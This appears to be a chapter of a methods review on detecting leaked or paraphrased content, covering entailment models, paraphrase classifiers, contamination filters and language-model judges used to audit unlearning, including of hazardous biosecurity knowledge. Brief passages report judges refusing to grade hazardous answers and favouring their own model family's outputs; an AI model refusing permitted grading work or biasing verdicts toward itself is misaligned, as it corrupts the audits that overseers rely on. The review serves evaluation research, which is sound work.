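### Which sentence follows from which

An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Swapping the two texts can change the result. The table shows the labels that a perfect entailment model would assign for the pump manual.

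| Answer | Does the answer entail the reference? | Does the reference entail the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Start the pump only after shutting the valve. | Yes | Yes |
| The valve must be closed and the oil checked before the pump is started. | Yes | No |
| The valve must not be wide open when the pump is started. | No | Yes |
| The valve must be opened before the pump is started. | No | No |
| Nobody may start the pump while the red lamp is lit. | No | Only given the fact that the lamp lights only while the valve is open |

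An audit for leaked facts should use the answer as the premise and the reference as the hypothesis. This direction flags the answer about the valve and the oil, which reveals the whole instruction along with something else. The opposite direction would miss that answer and would also flag statements too vague to reveal anything, because a reference entails every weaker version of itself.

*Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (Nighojkar and Licato, 2021) defines two sentences as paraphrases if and only if each entails the other. This two-way test is stricter than one-way entailment and suits an auditor who wants to check that a reworded question still has the same meaning. It is too strict for detecting leaks, because a single added remark about the oil would make it miss a leak.

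The one-way test can miss a partial leak when a reference contains several facts. In one of Nighojkar and Licato's examples, the original sentence reports that an evacuation went smoothly and that nobody told the passengers what was happening. The rewritten sentence keeps only the first fact, so it doesn't entail the original. In an audit, a model that revealed only one of two secret facts would pass. Splitting the reference into single facts, as the question generator LUCID does, avoids this. The auditor also has to join very short answers to their questions, because a phrase like "Closing the valve" isn't a statement and entails nothing by itself.

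Real entailment models also make mistakes. The one that Nighojkar and Licato used raised a false alarm by accepting "Fracture a leg!" as equivalent to "Break a leg!". It also rejected a rewrite that only added "Florida" after "Fort Lauderdale", apparently because it didn't know where the city is. The second error comes from the stricter test, which requires entailment in both directions, since recognizing that the longer sentence entails the shorter one takes no knowledge of geography.

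### Trained paraphrase classifiers

A paraphrase classifier takes both texts at once and outputs the probability that they mean the same thing. An embedding model compresses each text separately, whereas a classifier can compare the two word by word. In principle, it can detect that "The pump must be closed before the valve is started" differs in meaning from the manual's instruction, although both contain exactly the same words. Whether it does in practice depends heavily on its training data.

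*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) is a test built from such pairs, for example "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". A program swapped words or names of the same type within a sentence and kept the results that sounded natural. To get true paraphrases with similar wording, the researchers also translated sentences into German and back. Five people rated each pair, and the final collection has 108,463 pairs.

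The classifier BERT, trained on pairs of Quora questions, was right on 90.5% of ordinary Quora pairs but on only 33.5% of the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. About 31% of those PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so a classifier that accepted every pair would do almost as well, and BERT's errors were probably nearly all false alarms. It had learned to treat pairs with the same words as paraphrases, which works on Quora because 80% of pairs with the same words in a different order are paraphrases. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to its training raised its accuracy on PAWS to 85.0% without lowering it on Quora. A simpler classifier that ignored word order improved only from 29% to 30%, so the extra data is of little help to a model that can't use word order.

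Nighojkar and Licato tested the opposite case, paraphrases that share few words. They paid people up to a dollar to rewrite a sentence so that it stayed equivalent to the original but looked as different as possible. A classifier trained on Twitter paraphrases made predictions on the 5,007 resulting pairs that had a correlation of 0.22 with the correct labels, where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect, compared with 0.36 on an older collection of news sentences. Adding some of the new pairs to its training data raised the correlation on the rest to 0.44. However, an entailment model supplied the "correct" labels, including the one for the fractured leg, so the classifier may have been right in some of the cases counted as errors.

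Training on one kind of difficult pair doesn't produce a good general detector. *PARAPHRASUS* (Michail, Clematide and Opitz, 2024) brings together ten datasets to show this. The benchmark is unusually helpful for an auditor because it measures misses and false alarms on separate data. Two datasets contain only paraphrases. One has short equivalent sentences from an annotation project's guidelines, and the other has article sentences rewritten for different reading levels. Five contain only pairs that differ in meaning, drawn from research on entailment and sentence similarity. The other three are mixed.

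They tested a multilingual classifier, XLM-R, trained on PAWS, and a small general-purpose language model, Llama 3 8B, which they simply asked for a yes or no answer. The language model's three prompts differed only in the phrase describing what to look for.

| Detector | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-R trained on PAWS | 18.3% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, asked about "paraphrases" | 11.8% | 9.3% |
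| Llama 3 8B, asked about "semantically equivalent" sentences | 41.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, asked about sentences "expressing the same content" | 36.4% | 1.6% |

XLM-R had the lowest error rate on the multilingual version of PAWS, at 15.2%, but it raised by far the most false alarms on four of the five datasets that contain no paraphrases. It accepted as paraphrases nearly half of the sentence-similarity pairs that clearly differed in meaning. Michail and colleagues mixed random, obviously different pairs into its training data. Adding many of these pairs reduced misses to 3.2% but raised false alarms to 69.1%. They also had Llama relabel the PAWS training pairs, which made the trained classifier worse.

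The wording of the prompt can change an audit's result. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 answers leak and that these error rates carry over. Llama would flag about 18 of the leaks and 91 answers that don't leak if asked about "paraphrases", but about 12 leaks and 12 non-leaking answers if asked about "semantically equivalent" sentences. The first prompt is better for selecting answers for people to check. The second gives a better estimate of the total, with 24 flags for 20 leaks, but misses about eight of the leaks.

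Llama made some surprisingly basic errors. Under all three prompts, it rejected "The disaster saddened the girl" as a paraphrase of "The girl was saddened by the disaster". It also accepted a pair in which one sentence says sleeper cells are the only significant threat and the other says the coming threat was not from sleeper cells. Its misses on the reading-level data are harder to judge, since a simplified sentence may have lost part of its meaning.

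Michail and colleagues also labelled 338 pairs of very similar sentences by hand. Only 32% were paraphrases, so labelling every pair "not a paraphrase" would give an error rate of 32%. Every detector they tried did worse, with error rates from 38% to 63%. The two annotators, a semantics researcher and a student, also found the pairs hard. They disagreed on 56 and couldn't settle 13 of those even after discussion.

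Larger models have not clearly solved the problem. In *SPARTA*, Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues (2025) labelled 310 rewritten instructions for an image-analysis system as valid paraphrases or not, then tested two language models on them. With the simple "paraphrases" prompt, Qwen3-32B recognised 96.4% of the valid paraphrases, but only 48.0% of the pairs it accepted were valid. These percentages are consistent with the model missing 4 of 111 valid pairs and wrongly accepting 116 of 199 invalid ones.

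They then added two filters. One rejected pairs with an embedding similarity below 0.825, and the other rejected changes in capitalisation or final punctuation. By the same arithmetic, false alarms fell from 116 to 58 and misses rose from 4 to 15. With a longer prompt that included a scoring scale and ten examples, the filtered version made 46 false alarms and 17 misses. An auditor should discount these false alarms somewhat, because a paraphrase can be labelled invalid for a missing capital letter, which has no bearing on whether a fact has leaked.

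### The 2023 study of rephrased exam questions

One of the earliest direct comparisons of these methods comes from research on keeping test questions out of a model's training data, where they would inflate its score. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked whether the usual filters would catch reworded or translated questions. An audit's detector performs the same task, but it compares a model's answers with removed content instead of training text with test questions.

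Training on reworded test material raised benchmark scores substantially. Llama 2 13B's score on MMLU, a broad academic exam, rose from 54.8% to 85.9% after training on a reworded copy of the exam, and to 80.9% after training on a Chinese translation instead. On HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, CodeLlama 13B's score rose from 36.0% to 81.1% after training on rewritten solutions.

To test the detectors, Yang and colleagues took three MMLU subjects. For each they assembled 200 pairs, of which 100 matched a question with its rewording and 100 matched questions at random. They scored each detector by F1, which in terms of hits and errors is

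$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{hits}}{2 \times \text{hits} + \text{misses} + \text{false alarms}}$$

The first detector looked for any shared 10-gram. Two others compared embeddings with a cosine threshold of 0.5, one using a model built for English and the other a multilingual model. The last, their own method, uses an embedding search to find the training texts closest to each test question, then has a language model such as GPT-4 decide whether any of them is the same question.

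| Detector | Algebra, reworded | Algebra, Chinese | Sociology, reworded | Sociology, Chinese | US history, reworded | US history, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-gram | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| English embeddings | 0.985 | 0.179 | 0.985 | 0.020 | 0.805 | 0 |
| Multilingual embeddings | 0.934 | 0.939 | 0.985 | 1 | 0.111 | 0.985 |
| Search, then language model | 0.960 | 0.990 | 0.940 | 0.950 | 0.970 | 0.980 |

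F1 combines misses and false alarms, but the scores on unaltered questions can be used to separate them if we assume that a detector recognised all 100 identical pairs and raised the same number of false alarms in every condition. The English embedding model scored 0.980 on unaltered history questions, which implies four false alarms in 100 random pairs. Its score of 0.805 on reworded history questions implies 30 misses in 100. By the same calculation, it missed one or two of the reworded questions in algebra and sociology, but 90 and 99 of the translations, respectively.

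The 10-gram detector missed every reworded question. On the same assumption, its score of 0.816 on unaltered history questions implies that it also flagged 45 of the 100 random pairs. Long runs of shared words are common in exams, where different questions may have identical lists of options.

The multilingual model's 0.111 is the odd figure in the table. The model detected nearly all the Chinese translations of the history questions but only about six of the English rewordings. The fixed threshold may be one cause. Yang and colleagues plotted the similarity of different questions within each subject and found that no single threshold suits every subject. A threshold of 0.8 works for algebra but misses reworded sociology questions, while 0.4 produces many false alarms in algebra. An auditor therefore can't assume that a threshold set on one topic will work on another.

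For code, Yang and colleagues built another 200 pairs from HumanEval, using solutions rewritten in Python or translated into C and JavaScript.

| Detector | Rewritten Python | Translated to C | Translated to JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-gram | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CodeLlama embeddings, threshold 0.9 | 0.903 | 0.438 | 0.503 |
| English text embeddings, threshold 0.6 | 0.938 | 0.774 | 0.788 |
| Search, then language model | 0.995 | 0.974 | 0.980 |

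In the same reconstruction, the CodeLlama embeddings missed 12 Python rewrites, 70 C translations and 64 JavaScript translations. The English text model missed 9, 35 and 33 respectively. Its better result is surprising, although the two models also used different thresholds. The two-step method missed one Python rewrite, five C translations and four JavaScript translations, with no false alarms.

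These results show that a two-step check can recognise rewording that word matching misses completely. They are weaker evidence about false alarms, because the 100 pairs in each set that were not rewordings were random, and two random sociology questions are rarely as alike as "closed" and "opened" versions of the same instruction. The experiment also gave the detectors the pairs to compare. In a real search, the language model checks only the passages that the embedding step retrieves, so it will miss any rewording that step ranks too low.

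Yang and colleagues left open whether one type of near match counts as contamination. In one arithmetic problem, Emil is 19 and will be half his father's age and twice his brother's when he turns 24. Another problem has the same structure but uses Diane, who is 16, and the ages when she turns 30. The researchers didn't measure how their detectors handle such pairs. In an unlearning audit, flagging such a pair would usually be a false alarm, as with the changed numbers that soft pattern matching accepted.

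On real training sets, the two-step method found reworded versions of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems in CodeAlpaca, a collection of programming exercises written by a language model. It found 31 in a sample of The Stack, a large public code collection. In one pair from a mathematics collection, one problem asks how many three-digit numbers are "multiples of 11" and the other asks how many are "divisible by 11".

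### Semantic duplicates in 2026

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, repeated this kind of search on a much larger scale. They embedded about 260 gigabytes of text from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, which took two days on eight processors. For each test problem, they used Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, to identify semantic duplicates among candidates from the most similar 0.1% of training texts. They then rechecked the flagged pairs with a stronger model.

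Their definition of a duplicate is broader than paraphrase. A training problem counts if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test problem, so a harder problem that includes the test problem also counts. This resembles one-way entailment, where an answer may contain more than the reference. They found such duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems they used from CodeForces, a programming competition site.

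They then took the duplicates they had found and ran the filters that AI companies describe in published reports. The best filter, a search for shared runs of 50 characters, caught 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All the filters together, including some standard baselines, caught 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates. These figures may slightly understate the filters' performance, because Olmo's developers had already filtered the data and could have removed the easiest cases. Even so, the filters missed around 90% or more of the duplicates, which is consistent with Yang and colleagues' results of zero for 10-gram matching.

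In the same search, the share of pairs that were duplicates rose with cosine similarity. It was under 1% for similarities below about 0.35, climbed steeply between 0.4 and 0.7, and reached 60–85% above 0.8, so 15–40% of even the most similar pairs were not duplicates.

A training experiment supports the distinction between similar and duplicate text. Olmo 3 scored 66.0% on MuSR, a set of murder mysteries. Training it on rewritten versions of half the mysteries raised its score on the other half to between 86% and 88%. Training it on the texts closest to the mysteries in embedding space, none of which were duplicates, left its score between 65% and 69%. These texts evidently lacked whatever raised the score, although an embedding detector with a low enough threshold would have flagged them.

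Spiesberger and colleagues checked Gemini against their own labels on 190 pairs. It accepted at least 96% of the pairs that stated the same problem. Its misses were concentrated in pairs where the training problem contained the test problem, of which it missed 30.4% for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs.

They also trained two smaller classifiers to imitate these verdicts, hoping to replace similarity thresholds with a better method that needed little enough compute to run on a whole corpus.

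| Classifier | Duplicates missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 15 of 140 (10.7%) | 3 of 420 (0.7%) |
| CodeForces | 21 of 128 (16.4%) | 3 of 384 (0.8%) |

These error rates are much lower than XLM-R's on PARAPHRASUS, but the comparison favors the new classifiers. Each one handled only the type of problem it was trained on, and its reference labels came from Gemini instead of people, so its errors add to Gemini's own. An auditor could train a similar classifier for one forget set, but would still need some human labels to measure its error rate.

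### Entailment scores for hazardous-knowledge questions

WMDP's questions are multiple-choice, so a detector has no wording to compare. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) also had models write their answers to WMDP questions. They applied twelve unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with texts on biosecurity as the forget set, and measured the share of written answers that entailed the correct one. The written answer was the premise and the correct answer was the hypothesis, which is the right direction for detecting leaks. Each prompt included two sample questions with concise answers, so that a model wouldn't fail just because of how it formatted its answer.

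The table covers four of the thirteen models. ELM trains a model to imitate what the original model would write if prompted to answer as a novice in the subject.

| Model | Entailment score | 95% interval | Score from a judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.68–0.73 | 0.62 |
| NPO | 0.02 | 0.01–0.03 | 0.01 |
| RMU | 0.16 | 0.14–0.18 | 0.12 |
| ELM | 0.38 | 0.35–0.40 | 0.31 |

NPO and RMU score almost the same on multiple-choice questions, with accuracies of 0.28 and 0.27 where guessing gives 0.25. But in written answers, RMU gives the correct content eight times as often as NPO. ELM still gives it more than half as often as the original model. Using a larger entailment model barely changed these figures, and GPT-4o mini, used as a judge, ranked the four models in the same order.

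Part of NPO's low score comes from broken output, so the score doesn't show that NPO removes knowledge most thoroughly. In the sample answer that Fan and colleagues print, the NPO model writes "@nate" over and over. That text entails nothing, so the entailment model correctly doesn't flag it. This result isn't evidence of forgetting, since a model that can't write a sentence will score zero on any subject.

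Fan and colleagues looked at the scores the models gave to possible next words. NPO had pushed all four option letters down to similarly low scores, while the fragments of its gibberish scored much higher, so its wrong choice of letter was a by-product of general suppression. RMU's scores stayed closer to the original model's, with the options in a different order. NPO also damaged performance outside the forget set. Its accuracy on MMLU was 0.46, compared with 0.60 for RMU, and it was substantially worse than RMU at following instructions and solving arithmetic problems in writing.

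The RMU model's answer to the same sample question is a string of ordinary words that makes no sense, so its score of 0.16 may also understate the knowledge it retains. Reporting the share of readable answers next to the entailment score would help separate lost knowledge from lost fluency, because a low score is stronger evidence of lost knowledge when the answers are fluent but wrong.

The intervals in the table measure only the uncertainty from the limited number of questions, not the entailment model's errors. Fan and colleagues estimate those errors only by checking that different judges agree, which can't detect mistakes the judges share. The comparison also has no control model, so it is unclear how much of RMU's 0.16 comes from surviving knowledge and how much from good guesses or false alarms.

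## Language models as judges

An entailment model tests for one fixed relation between two texts. A judge model is a general-purpose language model that can apply whatever rules the auditor writes, such as accepting a surname without a first name. The drawback is that two audits that use a judge can define a leak differently.

### What the judge reads

The judge usually receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer. Like an entailment model, it needs the question to interpret very short answers. It also needs the reference because it may be unable to answer correctly without it.

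Singh and colleagues, whose worst-case test depends on a judge, gave these three texts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked for "YES" or "NO". Their prompt, about a page long, requires the answer to contain all the information that the question asks for. Surnames must match exactly, but first names can be missing. The prompt allows unit conversions and some rounding, so it accepts "around 8 by 12 inches" for a sheet of A4 paper that measures 8.27 by 11.69 inches. That tolerance would be a mistake in an audit of phone numbers or doses, so an auditor can't simply copy the prompt.

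Other studies use grades. The judge in *Leak@k* grades written answers to WMDP's hazardous-knowledge questions on three levels: the answer supports the correct option, offers relevant knowledge without supporting it directly, or is uninformative. *REDaCT* (2026) scores the reasoning that a model writes before its answer from 0 to 1, based on how far it retains, reconstructs or hints at the forgotten fact.

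Grades hold more information than a yes or no, but they leave more room for systematic error. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined 48 comparisons between rules for selecting a model's answers, and checked whether the judge's systematic error pushed against the preference of human graders. With a five-point scale, it did so in 29 comparisons for one judge model and 21 for another. When the judges only named the type of error and a fixed table turned that into a score, it did so in 4 comparisons for each judge. An auditor who wants more than two outcomes should therefore probably define categories and decide separately what score each one gets. A numerical scale can go badly wrong, as in the rubric by Li, Wang and colleagues, which gave the top grade to both "success" at unlearning and "identical meaning".

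### Partial answers, hedges and refusals

Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say*, had GPT-4 give each answer two separate yes-or-no labels. "Reproduction" means that the answer contains the original content in any form, including synonyms and paraphrases. "Hallucination" means that it adds plausible but incorrect information. In their example, the invented author Evelyn Desmet is a writer of dystopian fiction in the reference but a romance novelist in the model's answer, so the answer is a hallucination but not a reproduction.

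A single yes-or-no verdict would group that answer with "I don't know". The difference matters to a developer who doesn't want a chatbot inventing facts about people, but it is little evidence of forgetting, since a model retrained without data about the authors would presumably invent answers too. Tan and colleagues' unlearning method scored zero on both labels, with replies like "Nobody knows." Yet its forget quality, which measures similarity to a retrained model, was only 0.17, compared with 0.89 for a rival method that tended to invent answers. They argue that refusing is better than inventing when privacy is at stake. That is a reasonable product decision, but a different aim from matching a retrained model.

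The two rubrics also differ on partial answers. The table applies their written rules to four cases. The first three answers come from Tan and colleagues' samples, and the last is an example in Singh and colleagues' prompt.

| Reference | Answer | Must contain all the information | Any form of the content counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Father a noted chef, mother an acclaimed writer | Father a chef, then gibberish | Forgotten | Leak |
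| Themes of resilience, heritage, wisdom and transformation | Resilience, heritage and transformation | Forgotten | Leak |
| Born in Brussels, Belgium | "Evelyn Desmet is a Belgian author" | Forgotten | Arguable |
| Angela Merkel | "Germany never had a female chancellor. However, Angela Merkel was the first." | Leak | Leak |

Exam graders normally require all the information, because a half-right answer shouldn't earn full marks. In an audit, the same rule lets a model pass even if it names three of four secret themes. The rule did little harm in Singh and colleagues' dataset, LPF, because nearly every answer is a single name, date or place. Splitting longer references into single facts helps a judge as much as it helps an entailment model. *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of language models for language teaching, already has its judge give a separate pass-or-fail verdict on each criterion.

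Singh and colleagues' prompt handles hedging better. An answer that both states and denies the fact counts as remembered, and so does a refusal that names the key person. For example, "I can't confirm that Bridget Bishop was the first person executed at Salem" would be a leak. This is right if the concern is what a reader can learn from the answer. An answer that lists ten possible years is harder to score, because the correct one may be there by luck. Asking a control model the same questions shows how often this happens.

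A judge designed for ordinary testing may also ignore part of a model's output. The judge prompt in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) instructs the judge to ignore intermediate reasoning and grade only the final answer. Under this prompt, a model that works out the removed fact in its reasoning and then declines to answer would pass the audit, even if the user can read the reasoning.

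### Checking the judge against people

Singh and colleagues used a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve to compare ROUGE-L and their judge with human decisions on 360 answers to LPF questions. The curve plots the share of leaks a detector flags against the share of answers without leaks that it flags, as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. A perfect detector reaches the top-left corner, where it flags every leak and nothing else, and guessing follows the diagonal. ROUGE-L matched the human decisions poorly. The judge has no threshold, so it appears as a single point, which was close to the top-left corner.

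The result is believable, but the design favours the judge. The six evaluators saw the judge's verdict along with the question, the reference and the answer, and had to say whether the verdict was correct. People who see a plausible verdict first tend to accept it. The paper's headline figure of 96.7% is the share of answers on which all six evaluators agreed, not the judge's accuracy. Some of the answers were also easy to judge, because the sample covered every method in the main comparison, including one that produces only gibberish and one that has learned to reply "No idea".

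*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) tests whether AI agents forget stored information on request. It avoided the first problem by hiding the judge's verdict until the annotator had scored the answer. The annotator and the judge agreed on 98 of 100 answers. If the annotator was always right, the judge recognised 53 of 54 correct answers and wrongly accepted one of 46 incorrect ones. This is better evidence that judges can work, although with only 46 incorrect answers tested, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 12%.

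Comparing only the total scores is an even weaker check. *MLUBench* (2026), a benchmark for repeated unlearning in models that handle images and text, compares GPT-4o's scores with those of two doctoral students on ten sets of answers. The average gap is 0.03, which the paper calls highly consistent. But one pair of scores is 0.070 and 0.010, a sevenfold difference in the low range where a successful unlearning method would presumably score. In the other pairs, misses and false alarms may have cancelled out.

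How much does replacing ROUGE-L with a judge change an unlearning result? Singh and colleagues say that it changes the ranking of methods on RWKU, the benchmark of famous people. Their ranking table, however, compares ROUGE with the judge's worst-case score, which changes the detector and the number of attempts together. Their single-wording scores make it possible to separate the two. (ROUGE is an average overlap and the judge's score is a share of correct answers, so the comparison is rough.)

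| Method | Blanks, ROUGE | Blanks, judge | Questions, ROUGE | Questions, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent (mild) | 40.1 | 44.0 | 34.6 | 40.5 |
| GradDiff | 4.7 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| DPO | 22.5 | 31.9 | 19.6 | 28.2 |
| NPO | 22.5 | 33.7 | 22.3 | 24.4 |

The judge detected noticeably more surviving knowledge for DPO and NPO but made almost no difference for GradDiff. Changing the detector raised NPO's score on the fill-in-the-blank questions from 22.5 to 33.7. Adding rewordings and worst-case scoring then raised it to 55.4, an increase about twice as large.

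### A cheaper trained substitute

A large judge has to process a long prompt for every answer, which takes a lot of computation when each fact needs dozens of attempts. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a small classifier, with 210 million parameters, to do the same job. It reads the question, the reference and the candidate answer together and outputs the probability that the answer is correct. They trained it on about a million answers that a larger language model, Nemotron-Super, had labelled right or wrong. Training took about 20 hours of processor time, and grading one answer takes about 0.2 seconds on an ordinary laptop.

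In their comparison, the usual alternative to the classifier extracts the text after "Final answer:" and applies a simple match. Average accuracy rose from 88.8% with this method to 97.7% with the classifier on multiple-choice questions, from 87.3% to 93.9% on mathematics, and from 73.0% to 89.2% on questions about a supplied passage. The passage questions are the most relevant to unlearning because their answers are free text and the simple match is ROUGE-L. The first column below shows the accuracy of a grader that marks everything correct, which follows from the share of right answers in each dataset.

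| Dataset | Everything "correct" | ROUGE-L | Qwen-3 14B as judge | Gemma-3 12B as judge | Small classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 71.0% | 75.6% | 86.3% | 89.6% | 90.8% |
| SQuAD-v2 | 53.5% | 72.3% | 81.1% | 81.1% | 89.3% |
| CoQA | 76.5% | 67.0% | 80.9% | 90.0% | 88.2% |
| DROP | 60.2% | 77.0% | 89.5% | 92.5% | 88.2% |

The classifier did best on HotpotQA and SQuAD-v2, which supplied some of its training examples. On CoQA and DROP, which the classifier wasn't trained on, Gemma was more accurate. The claim that a small model can match judges many times its size is therefore roughly right, but the classifier's training gave it an advantage on half of these datasets. On CoQA, ROUGE-L was less accurate than marking every answer correct.

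Two side experiments are useful for designing any judge. Removing the question from the classifier's input lowered its accuracy on the passage-based tasks from 89.2% to 84.2%, but hardly changed its accuracy on the other tasks. Letting the large judges write out their reasoning before the verdict didn't make them more accurate.

The accuracy figures measure agreement with Nemotron's labels. Eleven people checked 3,212 of these labels and agreed with 97.5% of them. About a third of the disagreements involved answers that could reasonably go either way, and 22% involved long answers with several valid parts. The classifier may do worse in an unlearning audit, where many answers are garbled, evasive or half-refusals, because it was trained on ordinary models' answers, most of which were attempts at a correct answer. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues limit their claims to English questions with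 verifiable answers. An auditor could retrain the classifier on labelled answers from unlearned models, and 100,000 examples were enough for most of the gain in their tests.

### How judges go wrong

Judges given a reference answer in the prompt seem more likely to reject a correct answer than to accept a wrong one. In 624 answers to open questions, *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* counted 5 errors that were too lenient and 66 that were too strict. Most of the strict errors occurred because the reference was incomplete, for instance because it listed only some of several correct answers. In an audit, an overly strict verdict is a missed reproduction, which makes unlearning look more successful than it was. Adding alternative correct answers to the reference is an easy way to reduce the problem.

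In graded scoring too, a judge's errors are often in one direction. On essay ratings, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that between 88% and 99.5% of each judge's errors were below the human rating. But the direction depends on the judge. *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian benchmark for remembering facts about users, sorted two judges' errors by hand. POLLUX was too strict about incomplete answers or extra detail, and some of its verdicts contradicted its own written reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 accepted wrong answers as correct in 21 of its 96 errors and labelled another 30 wrong answers "incomplete". Those 30 errors do no harm if the auditor counts incomplete answers as wrong, but they create false alarms if partial answers count as leaks.

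A judge's own knowledge can interfere with the comparison. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct references with different answers. Judges often overruled a replacement that conflicted with what they had learned in training, and the problem almost disappeared when the two agreed. In a small check with 50 human-labelled examples, *Task Matters* (2025) likewise found that GPT-4o tended to favour its own knowledge. TOFU avoids this problem because its authors are invented, so judges have no prior knowledge of them. The problem could be serious when a person wants a false allegation removed. The reference would then be the allegation, and a judge whose training contradicts it might mark an answer repeating it as incorrect. The audit would then wrongly record successful forgetting.

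Judges also tend to favour answers from their own model or model family. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured this with criteria that a program can check. When an answer failed a criterion, judges could be more than 50% more likely to mark the criterion as satisfied if they had written the answer themselves. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, the bias shifted scores by up to 10 points. Combining several judges reduced the bias but did not remove it. In an audit, the effect depends on how the criterion is worded. Wrongly marking "the answer contains the removed fact" as satisfied causes a false alarm, while wrongly marking "the model has forgotten the fact" as satisfied causes a miss. The simplest precaution is to choose a judge from a different family than the audited model. *Beyond the Surface*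 (2025) found that rewriting all answers in one style also weakens the bias, but in an audit the rewriting could add or remove the detail being checked.

Evidence on how much prompt wording matters is mixed. Singh and colleagues reworded their instructions in two ways and tried a newer version of Gemini, and no score moved by more than one point. But changing one phrase in Michail and colleagues' short prompt for Llama 3 8B more than tripled its misses. Singh and colleagues had a stronger judge, detailed rules with worked examples, and answers of a few words, any of which could explain the stability. Their two judges are also closely related models. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) notes that a prompting strategy tested on one judge may not have the same effect on another. The judges it covers also had to read other languages.

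Judges agree more on some questions than on others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o gave the same verdict on 94% of the answers that *REDaCT* compared. In *GRACE* (2026), three judges agreed strongly on five of six aspects of unlearned models' output. On the sixth, "deviation quality", their agreement was 0.45, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. All three still preferred the same unlearning method on five of the six aspects. A ranking of methods can therefore stay the same despite disagreements that would make the absolute leak rate unreliable.

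### Judging hazardous answers

Commercial language models decline some requests about weapons or pathogens, so a judge may refuse to grade answers on these subjects, a problem that a test about Salem or invented authors doesn't have. Suppose that 40 of 200 answers leak and the judge refuses to grade half of those 40. If the audit's software treats anything other than "yes" as "no", the measured leak rate is 10%. If it drops the refusals, the rate is 11%. The true rate is 20%. Singh and colleagues dropped the roughly 1% of verdicts that failed on RWKU, which is harmless when failures are random. Refusals are unlikely to be random, because the most explicit answers are the most likely to trigger them. An audit should count refusals separately and have a person grade those answers.

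The judge may also lack information about which detail matters. The three-level rubric in *Leak@k* gives its middle grade to any "relevant factual or inferential knowledge", which could include a sentence from a school textbook. Suppose the only secret in the pump manual is a pressure setting. An answer that explains how pumps work and one that gives the exact pressure in a muddled explanation might both get the middle grade, though only the second reveals the secret.

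The nearest evidence on judges in expert subjects comes from medicine. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, describes judges that mistake polished presentation for substance and confuse chronic conditions with newly inferred ones, which inflated the scores of the models under test. It also warns that a judge may overlook errors typical of models in its own family. Most of these failures credit bad answers, so they would cause false alarms in an audit. But a judge that favors polished writing could also miss a dangerous detail in the broken prose that many unlearned models produce.

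The reference answer is itself a risk, because an auditor who uses a judge run by an outside company has to send it the removed content with every batch of answers. Checking that a model has forgotten a private address would mean sending the address to a third party, perhaps thousands of times. Yüce and colleagues raise this privacy concern about using large language models to annotate forget-set text, and it applies equally to judging. Running the judge on the auditor's own machines avoids the problem. The small classifier would fit on almost any of them, but it was trained on general benchmarks, which gives little reason to trust it on virology.

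### What experts add, and what they cost

Subject experts can decide in advance which details are dangerous, recognise them in unfamiliar terms, and settle cases where judges disagree, but they can't grade everything. Singh and colleagues' protocol tests 100 facts in 15 rewordings, each in two formats, which produces about 3,000 answers per model. Grading them would take 50 hours at an assumed minute each. Drawing 200 samples for each of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions would produce about 255,000 answers, or more than two years of full-time grading. Graders of hazardous material must also be people who may safely see it.

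Experts cost less as a check on the judge than as a replacement for it. *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) had five experts score 1,080 items and found only small differences from the judge's scores. Auditors can also use a sample like that to estimate the judge's error rates and correct its total. The experts' time may be even better spent on the rubric, because a judge with little knowledge of the subject can check for each critical detail they list.

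Human grades aren't necessarily better than a language model's. When Wei and colleagues asked people to rate whether a removed fact could be inferred from related facts, the model judge sometimes gave higher ratings than the people did. These cases often involved 50 to 100 supporting facts, and the human raters had trouble finding every path through them even with a diagram.

### Short facts and long procedures

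Most of the reassuring results come from short answers. Singh and colleagues limited answers on LPF to 50 tokens, and the classifier's tests used answers that are clearly right or wrong. These results support using judges to audit the removal of an address or a birth date, but they give much weaker support for using them to audit the removal of a laboratory protocol or a long set of instructions.

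A procedure has steps, quantities and an order, and an answer can get some of these right and others wrong. If a judge is correct about each of ten steps 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will be correct about all ten only 82% of the time. The relevant passages are also harder to find in longer answers. *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural errors in long answers, cites earlier work in which models and people agreed only moderately about which exact passages to mark.

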